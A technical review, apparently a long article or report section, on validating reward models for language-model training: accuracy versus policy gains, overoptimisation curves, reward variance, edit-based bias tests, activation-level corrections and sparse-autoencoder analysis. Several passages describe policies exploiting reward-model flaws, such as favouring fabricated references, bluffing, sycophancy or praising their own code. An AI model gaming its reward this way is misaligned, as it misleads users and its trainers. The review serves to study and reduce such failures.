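The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the three highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy coming from different lineages. But the lineages are closely related, since Tulu and Llama Instruct are separately fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. If a difference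 in fine-tuning is enough to cause the problem, the top-ranked reward model on a leaderboard may work poorly for a developer who downloads it. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of using the published reward model directly.

With only three such reward models and one policy, it is unclear how general the effect is. The researchers lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 to check whether it caused the gap, and the gap remained. Scores on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, also predicted best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

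### Errors that selection finds

Accuracy predicts training results only loosely, partly because it gives every test pair equal weight, while optimisation concentrates on the responses with the highest scores.

The simplest model of this treats the reward model's score as the true reward plus random noise. Wen and colleagues work through the case where both follow bell curves and the noise is independent of quality. If the true rewards have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation t, then

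accuracy = 1 − arctan(t/s)/π,

share of the gain that is real = s² / (s² + t²).

When the noise is as large as the real differences in quality, accuracy is 75% and half of any gain in score is real. If selection raises the average score by two points, true quality rises by one, and the other point comes from picking responses whose scores were too high by chance. The real share of the gain is about a fifth at 65% accuracy and about nine-tenths at 90%.

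This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. It is fairly benign, because true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. If it were the only problem, a developer would need to know only the reward model's accuracy, which would determine how much of the gain in score is real.

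Gao and colleagues had already found worse in 2022. They used a large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised policies towards the imitations. True reward rose, levelled off and then fell while the imitation's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, they fitted the gain in true reward with two curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

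reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how fast true quality improves at first, and β is how strongly overoptimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a slightly worse result. Larger imitations and more training data delay the decline.

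Wen and colleagues later drew similar curves for their ten reward models and found that the decline depended heavily on which model served as the true reward. With the model trained on clean labels in that role, true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly every substitute. Some pairings in the two cases had similar accuracies, so the errors can't all have been independent noise, and accuracy alone wasn't enough to tell which kind they were.

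Rare errors can do disproportionate damage. Suppose a reward model ranks every ordinary response perfectly but gives its highest scores to answers with fabricated references. The initial policy writes one such answer in every 200, so about 1% of random test pairs contain one, and the reward model's held-out accuracy is about 99%. With best-of-16 sampling, such an answer is among the candidates, and therefore wins, 8% of the time. With best-of-1,000, one wins 99% of the time.

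Reinforcement learning can produce the same result. Suppose each answer with fabricated references scores one point above ordinary answers, which all score about the same, and the penalty β is 0.1. The best policy under the formula from Rafailov and colleagues then fabricates references in about 99% of its answers.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that low training error does not guarantee low regret. For a given distribution of test data, a small enough error does keep regret low. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Adding a penalty for moving away from the initial policy does not remove the problem. A developer therefore can't assume that an accuracy target such as 95% is safe for every dataset and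 policy.

Testing the reward model on responses from the current policy would catch some of these errors, because the test would then include the responses that optimisation favours. The developer would have to collect new labels and repeat the test as the policy changes during training.

### Reward variance and slow learning

A reward model can also fail without ranking anything wrongly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examine a property they call reward variance. For a given prompt x and policy π, they define it as

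Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)²,

where y is a response sampled from the policy and r̄ is the average score of such responses. Equivalently, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. It is high when the policy's likely responses get very different scores and low when they get nearly the same score.

Unlike accuracy, variance depends on the gaps between scores. Changing a reward model's scores for three responses from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the variance by a factor of 1,600.

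Reinforcement learning of this kind, called policy gradient, makes responses with above-average scores likelier and those with below-average scores less likely. If all the likely responses score about the same, none is far above average and the policy hardly changes. Razin's team prove a lower bound on the time this takes. The time needed for the average reward to rise by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

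(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

The main difficulty in the proof is showing that training stays slow after a slow start. Earlier work had established that the gradient, the direction and strength of the push on the policy's weights, is small when the variance is low, but the gradient could still have grown quickly once training began. The proof rules this out by showing that the quantities that govern how fast the gradient changes are also small.

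They also prove that accuracy can be almost irrelevant to how fast training raises the true reward. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but raises it much faster. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to a single good response, which the policy quickly learns to produce. This second result applies to a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable weight for every possible response, which no real language model has.

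Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no leaderboard can report a single value for it. A reward model that separates a weak policy's good answers from its bad ones may give nearly equal scores to all of a strong policy's answers. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train some policies quickly and others arbitrarily slowly, while a second does the reverse.

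#### The experiment

To test the theory, the team built reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the true reward and relabelled the preference dataset UltraFeedback with its scores. They then trained five reward models, each with a different share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy (a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model) rather than UltraFeedback. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but gave them scores that were closer together. The team put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

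| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

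The reward model with squeezed scores ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but this lead did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall, so higher accuracy mattered more the longer training went on. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically moved less from the initial policy to reach a given true reward.

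After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations are not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because the comparison covered only a handful of models, including one that the researchers had built to be accurate and slow. They also note that the relation between accuracy and gain can differ in other collections of models.

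A second experiment, with four published reward models, showed the opposite problem, high reward variance with low accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on RewardBench but had the highest variance for every policy tested. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. Which reward model produced the best policy depended on the starting policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one.

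Best-of-n doesn't depend on the variance of the scores, since moving them closer together doesn't change which response ranks first. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This helps explain why Wen's team and Malik's both found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results, although neither team had a perfectly accurate reward model.

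A developer could raise the variance a hundredfold by multiplying all the scores by ten, but this would also amplify the random error in the gradient, which in practice is estimated from a limited number of samples. In preliminary experiments, the authors found that rescaling didn't change the trends. They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between better and worse responses, but they don't settle how best to raise the variance.

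### Slow learning and learning the wrong thing

Reward models can therefore fail in two ways, which need different remedies. The policy may barely improve because the reward model hardly distinguishes between its responses. It may also change readily, but towards responses that score well without being better.

A developer can usually distinguish slow learning from learning the wrong thing by plotting the reward model's score during training alongside a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings of a small sample. If both stay flat, learning is slow. If the score climbs while quality stalls or falls, the policy is learning the wrong thing. The results for the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment don't show which failure occurred, because either one can leave a policy near its starting quality. The reward models' scores during those runs would help identify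 which it was.

An explanation of the reward model alone would not reveal that a policy will learn slowly from it. When Razin's team compressed ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range, they kept every ranking and the reasons behind it, so a validator who examined those reasons would find nothing wrong. Measuring the variance of the scores directly is easy and needs no human labels. A developer can sample several responses to each training prompt from the initial policy, score them, and compare the spread with that of other reward models on a common scale. The developer should repeat this whenever the policy changes.

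Explanations of what a reward model learned are more likely than held-out accuracy to reveal that it learned the wrong thing. If the hypothetical reward model above favours fabricated references, someone who discovers that its scores depend heavily on references can test what happens when the references are false. The same problem would lower held-out accuracy by only one point, if at all. But an explanation based only on typical responses could miss a feature that becomes common only after optimisation.

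Some errors also have no explanation. If a reward model's mistakes were independent noise, as in the bell-curve model, no feature would connect them, and selection would still favour responses whose scores happened to be too high. More training data or averaging several reward models could reduce that noise, but looking for its cause would not help.

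## Testing reward models with controlled changes to responses

To test whether a reward model rewards length, a validator can lengthen a response without improving it and see whether the score rises. The same method works for bullet points, a confident tone, agreement with the user, or any other property that an editor can add or remove. Unlike held-out accuracy, it can show which properties affect the score, but only if the edit changes nothing else about the response.

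### How the test works

The validator collects prompts and responses and picks a property that should not affect the score. A person, a program or a language model then writes a second version of each response that differs only in that property. The reward model scores both versions, and the validator averages the differences:

effect = average of [r(x, y with the property) − r(x, y without it)].

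The average difference in score between the original and changed responses is called the average treatment effect of the change. Both versions answer the same prompt, so subtracting their scores cancels the arbitrary offset for that prompt. The size of one point is still arbitrary, so comparing reward models requires dividing each model's effect by the spread of its scores.

The validator can also count how many verdicts flip. Suppose the preferred response in a pair scores 3.0 and the rejected one 2.4. Padding the rejected response flips the verdict if it adds 0.7 to that response's score, but not if it adds 0.5. The flip rate depends on how close the original scores were as well as on the strength of the bias, so the change in score is worth reporting alongside it.

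Correlations are weaker evidence than controlled changes. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and finds that longer responses score higher. This could mean that the reward model rewards length, or that the longer responses were more complete. Held-out accuracy leaves the same doubt, but padding the responses would distinguish a model that rewards length from one that rewards quality.

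An edit test can show what caused a change in score because a reward model is a fixed function that anyone can run on both versions of a response. For example, a validator can score the same answer with and without bullet points. If nothing else differs, the bullet points caused any change in score. Whether bullet points should affect the score is a separate judgement, and it may vary from prompt to prompt.

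### When the edit changes too much

A language model asked to lengthen an answer will often add useful information, and one asked to make an answer sound more confident may delete a warning the reader needed. The score may then change for a good reason, and the validator would wrongly report a bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for testing whether reward models favour vague answers. One is for generating a version that touches on many aspects of the topic without enough detail about any of them. Another is for generating a more concrete version that goes deeper into one aspect and is about as long as the vague one. Without the length requirement, researchers could confuse a preference for vagueness with a preference for length.

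Language models make unrequested changes even when their instructions are clear. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos when told to change only one other property. To see how much this matters, they planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

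Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turned the new version back into one that began with a vowel, which also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions lack typos, so comparing them gives the correct answer, zero. As the researchers added more typos across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate became more and more negative. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

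The method is provably unbiased if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the property being tested. Typo correction meets the first condition because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Added information violates it when the property is length, since lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. Rewriting twice would not remove that difference, so someone still has to read a sample of the edits.

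When Reber and colleagues applied the method to published reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than the gap between the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that reported length bias may come mostly from comparing average scores in this way. They also examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT had built to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. The new model had improved less than the comparison of averages indicated, and it may have begun to penalise complex answers.

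### Applying the same change to both responses

A validator can avoid the need for a perfectly neutral edit by making the same change to both responses in a preference pair. Adding stray quotation marks may make a response slightly worse, but if both responses get them, the better one should still win. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used this idea for most of the 28 changes that they applied to the original RewardBench. The changes fall into three groups:

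- fixed templates, such as extra spaces around punctuation or a meaningless phrase at the end
- imitations of everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors
- changes for code, maths or safety prompts, such as renaming the variables in a program

In a test of seven scalar and three generative reward models, all near the top of RewardBench, both kinds lost accuracy under controlled changes, and some changes pushed accuracy well below chance. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

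The maths results show how a flaw in a benchmark can raise accuracy. Every correct solution in RewardBench's maths data puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, which is direct evidence that reward models used the format as a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava found similar cues in RewardBench 2 but did not test whether reward models used them.

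Some of the other changes are closer to attacks. In one, the researchers added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the incorrect one. If these comments change a reward model's preference, a policy could exploit it by learning to praise its own code, but the failure is weak evidence about how well the model judges ordinary programs. In a reward model that Wu's team trained in the standard way, everyday paraphrasing lowered accuracy on chat prompts by 5.0 points, compared with 15.9 points for the other changes.

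They then trained a second version to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Its loss for each example was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the human rating, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets how much consistency counts.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original data | Consistent, original data | Standard, changed data | Consistent, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
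| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The consistent version was less accurate on every part of the original RewardBench, so a developer choosing by that accuracy would have picked the standard version. But the consistent version was more accurate on the changed data, except for safety, and it led to better responses, both when it picked the best of 64 and when the team fine-tuned a policy on its picks. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, preferred these responses to those obtained with the standard version in up to 59% of cases.

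### Biases in five reward models

More recent tests cover stronger reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models (including the Llama-based one that leads RewardBench 2), a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, smaller model built on DeBERTa. Most of the test questions had checkable answers, so the researchers could change an answer's style without changing whether it was right.

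The length test used school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct one of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct solution was unpadded and was much more likely to choose it when it was padded. Several of the newer models were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have gone too far. It is reasonable to score a padded answer lower, but these models sometimes scored it below an incorrect one.

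All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. A small penalty would be defensible if the reward model could tell that the answer was right, but the models also preferred wrong answers stated flatly to the same answers stated with doubt. A policy trained on such scores would learn to bluff. The order of the options in multiple-choice questions also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28% across answer positions.

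To test agreement with the user, the team kept only questions the reward model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
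| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column should be zero, since each model had already identified the right answer. The Allen Institute's model did best when the user was right and nearly worst when the user was wrong, as one would expect if it simply favours agreement with the user. The DeBERTa model often switched away from a correct answer even when the user had suggested that answer, so agreement alone cannot explain its errors. Its choice may shift with any change to the prompt.

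### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein's team then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for responses with a property, such as padding, and subtracted the average for responses without it. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that roughly represents the property. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new response:

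h′ = h − α (p·h) p,

where p·h measures how far the activations point along p and α is usually 1. If the final layer is linear, so that the score is w·h + b, this lowers the score by α (p·h)(w·p). The correction is therefore large for responses that have a lot of the property, and zero if the reward model gives the direction no weight.

This worked for the simpler biases. It narrowed the gaps between padded and ordinary solutions, reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models, and reduced the effect of position in three. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers do not consider this a significant loss, but they allowed for a drop of up to five points, as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

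The strength of the correction needs tuning for each model. A well-calibrated reward model should favour high stated confidence only when the answer is right. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and the answer being correct from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. The Llama-based model's preference for confidence had apparently depended partly on whether the answer was right, and the correction removed that useful information.

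Fein and colleagues could not correct sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user, in this way. They could not lower the score for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also lowering it for agreeing with right ones, or causing some other harm. The two kinds of agreement seem to lie along much the same direction in the activations, so removing that direction lowers the score of both.

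The team also found that rewards were correlated with how closely a response matched the writing style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. This result doesn't come from editing responses, so better writing by some of those models could explain part of it. The researchers argue that a single linear correction could not remove this bias either, because style is too entangled with content.

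### When a correction moves the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, argues that a correction can remove the spurious feature it targets and still leave the policy worse off, because suppressing one feature can push optimisation towards others that are correlated with it.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the initial policy's responses follow bell curves. Before the correction, the reward model gives g points per unit of length. The formula for the best policy from Rafailov and colleagues then implies that removing this reward changes the average of any other feature by

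−g × (covariance of that feature with length) / β,

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and the covariance is over the initial policy's responses. Suppose longer answers hedge more, so that confidence and length have a correlation of −0.5. Let g be 0.1 points per standard deviation of length and let β be 0.1. Removing the reward for length then raises average confidence by half a standard deviation. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length had been holding confidence down. If confident answers tended to be longer, the same correction would lower confidence instead.

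The outcome therefore depends on which features go together in the policy's own responses, and a fixed test set doesn't contain that information. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different initial policies. Every measure computed on the test data is identical, even one that uses the true quality of each response. After training, however, the correction has four different results:

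- The policy improves and no other spurious feature changes.
- The policy improves, but another spurious feature changes too.
- Another spurious feature changes and the policy does not improve.
- The policy gets worse with no change in the other spurious features.

To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Each score came from the Llama-based Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty. They trained the model four times at each of three penalty strengths.

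| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the initial policy's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

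It is less clear that optimisation "moved" from length to confidence. Shorter answers have less room for caveats and for working towards an answer, so brevity alone could have produced the same figures. The penalty was also a fixed amount per token and did not match any measured bias in the reward model. Fein and colleagues report that this reward model already penalised padding too heavily in maths, so an extra penalty may have made the overcorrection worse. Either way, the policy got worse on a measure that the penalty was not meant to change.

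Penalising length did not significantly change sycophancy in the training experiment, although the theory suggests that sycophancy might increase. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them.

Lamparth's team reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without another taking its place. Twelve reported better policies but did not track a specified set of other spurious features. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these five, including the activation method of Fein and colleagues, the decline appeared only when Lamparth's team retested the methods. The activation method still improved results for four of the five reward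 models.

The retest also revealed a problem with pooling scores across prompts. One published correction reduced the average correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models then gave higher scores to shorter responses, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt, not the pooled one.

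### Length as partial evidence of quality

A correction can also do harm without shifting another feature if the property it removes was partly a sign of quality. One of the five works with a reported decline is *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), which concerns length. As Fein and colleagues summarise it, existing methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and lead to poor results. The harm should occur mainly on prompts where people want a long answer, such as a request for a detailed plan. For these prompts, length is some evidence that the response does what the user asked, and a reward model that ignores length loses that evidence.

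Removing length information more thoroughly would not solve this. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that many corrections remove only the linear correlation between score and length, so a reward model could still favour, say, medium-length answers. They instead add a training penalty on mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, linear or not. They report less bias and better policies. But their objective treats all information about length as unwanted, even though they note in their introduction that people prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The weight on the penalty therefore has to balance removing length bias against preserving the preference for detail.

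### Choosing corrections for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) partly address both problems in *BiasReducer*, although they do not present it as a reply to Lamparth's team. BiasReducer can correct several biases at once and chooses the corrections separately for each dataset.

BiasReducer first trains a small network to find directions in the activations for named properties, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It trains on both natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites. A separate term absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, much like the typo corrections that Reber and colleagues had to cancel out. BiasReducer then reduces the weight that the reward model's final layer gives to each direction. It picks the strength that changes the scores most without lowering held-out accuracy by more than a set amount. For a new dataset,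 it can rank the corrections without preference labels, using how strongly the scores vary with each property and how much each correction would change the scores.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks that focus on bias. The table gives average accuracy and includes, for comparison, RRM, an earlier method that requires further training.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one correction | BiasReducer, several corrections |
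|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons from RM-Bench | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The gains with several corrections are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest is on Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of human preferences that conflict with style. The original reward models did much worse than chance there because they favored responses for their style. The corrected models are right about half the time, so they have lost most of that bias but still can't identify the response people preferred. A benchmark like this also can't detect overcorrection, because ignoring style always helps when style favors the wrong response. Detecting overcorrection would require prompts on which the longer or better-formatted response is the better one.

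The team also trained two policies with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after correction, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Training Qwen3-4B with the corrected reward model led to shorter answers (285 words on average, against 331) and higher quality (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers were also shorter, with almost the same quality. Sycophancy fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama.

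These measurements cover more than one property and were made on trained policies, which Lamparth and colleagues say is necessary. They leave out the policies' stated confidence and their accuracy on factual questions, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty. The sycophancy scores also don't show whether the policies still agree with users who are right, a behavior that Fein and colleagues' activation method failed to preserve. A developer could check all of this by asking the trained policies factual questions, with and without a suggested answer from the user, and recording the confidence and accuracy of the replies.

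## Finding the internal features that drive a score

Tests with edited responses cover only the properties somebody thought to edit. A reward model may also respond to properties nobody suspects, and a validator with the model's weights can look for these inside the network. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into thousands of separate features, probes test whether the activations contain particular information, and attribution methods divide the score among parts of the network. Each method can give a result that is easy to interpret but wrong about what drives the score, so a validator also needs to know what evidence would count against that result.

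### Early work on games

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied reward functions that scored images from simple games. They used gradient saliency to find the pixels where a small change would alter the reward most, and occlusion maps to see how the reward changed when they blurred one region at a time. They also tested their guesses on images they made by hand.

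In one game, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function took in the grid before and after each move, and it matched the true reward on ordinary play. But saliency showed that it depended almost entirely on the grid after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to give 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was, which works because the agent hides the goal by covering it. Tests on hand-made images supported this. The learned reward was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, even though the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them.

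In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward function relied mostly on the score display, which changes the moment the player scores. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the reward function relied on the ball instead.

These findings were correct but predicted behaviour poorly. When the researchers put a permanent second goal in the grid, the learned reward fell to about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on it still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Removing Seaquest's score display made the reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on the noisy reward performed somewhat comparably. The flaw in the grid game could still matter in an environment where touching some object removed every goal, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

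### Rewards that look different but are equivalent

A tool can highlight a change that makes no difference because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In games, one family of equivalent rewards comes from potential shaping:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after action a, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ is any function of the state. Whatever one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over a whole episode only −Φ(starting state) remains, and that is the same for every policy.

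Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is close to 1. Each step towards the goal then earns about one point, and each step away loses about one. A map of this reward is full of nonzero values, although the best policy is the same as for a reward with a single 1 at the goal.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplified a reward before looking at it. They searched for the Φ that minimized either the average size of the reward or the differences between consecutive rewards. In gridworlds, this recovered something close to the single goal square from rewards that shaping had made unreadable. Reward functions learned from comparisons or demonstrations stayed noisy. The method gave clean results on shaped versions of the true reward, so this noise was probably error in what the reward functions had learned. They also warn that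 equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to train on, so a simplified reward may not show how training will go.

A reward model for text gives each response one score, and the offset for each prompt is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to the score of every response doesn't change which one wins. An internal feature that added two points to every answer to a medical question would rank high on a list of features that move scores, even though it wouldn't affect which answer wins. To leave out such features, a validator should explain the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt rather than either score alone.

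### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so reading units one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations h as a sum of a few features:

ĥ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

so the network pays for poor reconstruction and also for using many features. Some versions keep only the most active features instead of charging for activity. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used 16,384 features with 64 active at a time.

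A scalar reward model usually computes its score from its last activations as w·h + c. If the autoencoder works on those activations, the score splits up too:

score ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant.

A feature with activity 3 and w·dᵢ = −0.4 lowers the score by 1.2. However, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct h may lose a small part of it that matters a great deal to the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, add the squared error in the score, (w·h − w·ĥ)², to the training loss to prevent this. (Another approach, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), is to build the autoencoder into the reward model.)

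At earlier layers, no such sum exists because the rest of the network transforms the features before the score is computed. The validator subtracts one feature's contribution, h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ, runs the remaining layers and measures how much the score changes. Fein's team used a similar subtraction to correct biases, but they built their directions from examples of biases they already suspected.

#### What the features of one reward model looked like

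One detailed attempt to find these features used a reward model with about seven billion parameters, built on GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features in each. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients and removed only the 300 features with the largest estimates. They then read the examples that each removal affected most, guessed what the feature represented and wrote new prompts to test the guess.

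One feature responded to "I don't know". In one pair, removing it raised the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other response's score unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. Other features lowered the score for parts of web addresses. Four others responded to an exchange of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score, and removing those four features took away much of the increase. The score also rose when the reply told users they had been right all along, and removing three features took away part of that increase.

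Some features didn't behave as expected on new prompts. They had seemed to respond to film titles and famous names, but the researchers came to suspect that the features responded to items in a list. The search also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so it could have missed features that determine close comparisons.

Readers of the study objected that some features, such as a penalty for web addresses, looked superficial and out of place in a model of human preferences. The researchers replied that the reward model was weak because it had learned from inconsistent data and was built on an old language model. Readers also objected that the hand-written prompts were unlike anything in the training data, so they might show only that the reward model handles strange text badly. That would still be worth knowing, since optimisation tends to produce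 strange text.

The hardest objection to answer was that a person could read high-scoring responses, guess at a bias and test it with edits, all without an autoencoder. The study did not compare its method with this one. The researchers replied that features can show what else an edit changed. For example, shortening a response might also remove its final full stop, and punctuation affected this reward model's scores.

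#### Features in newer reward models

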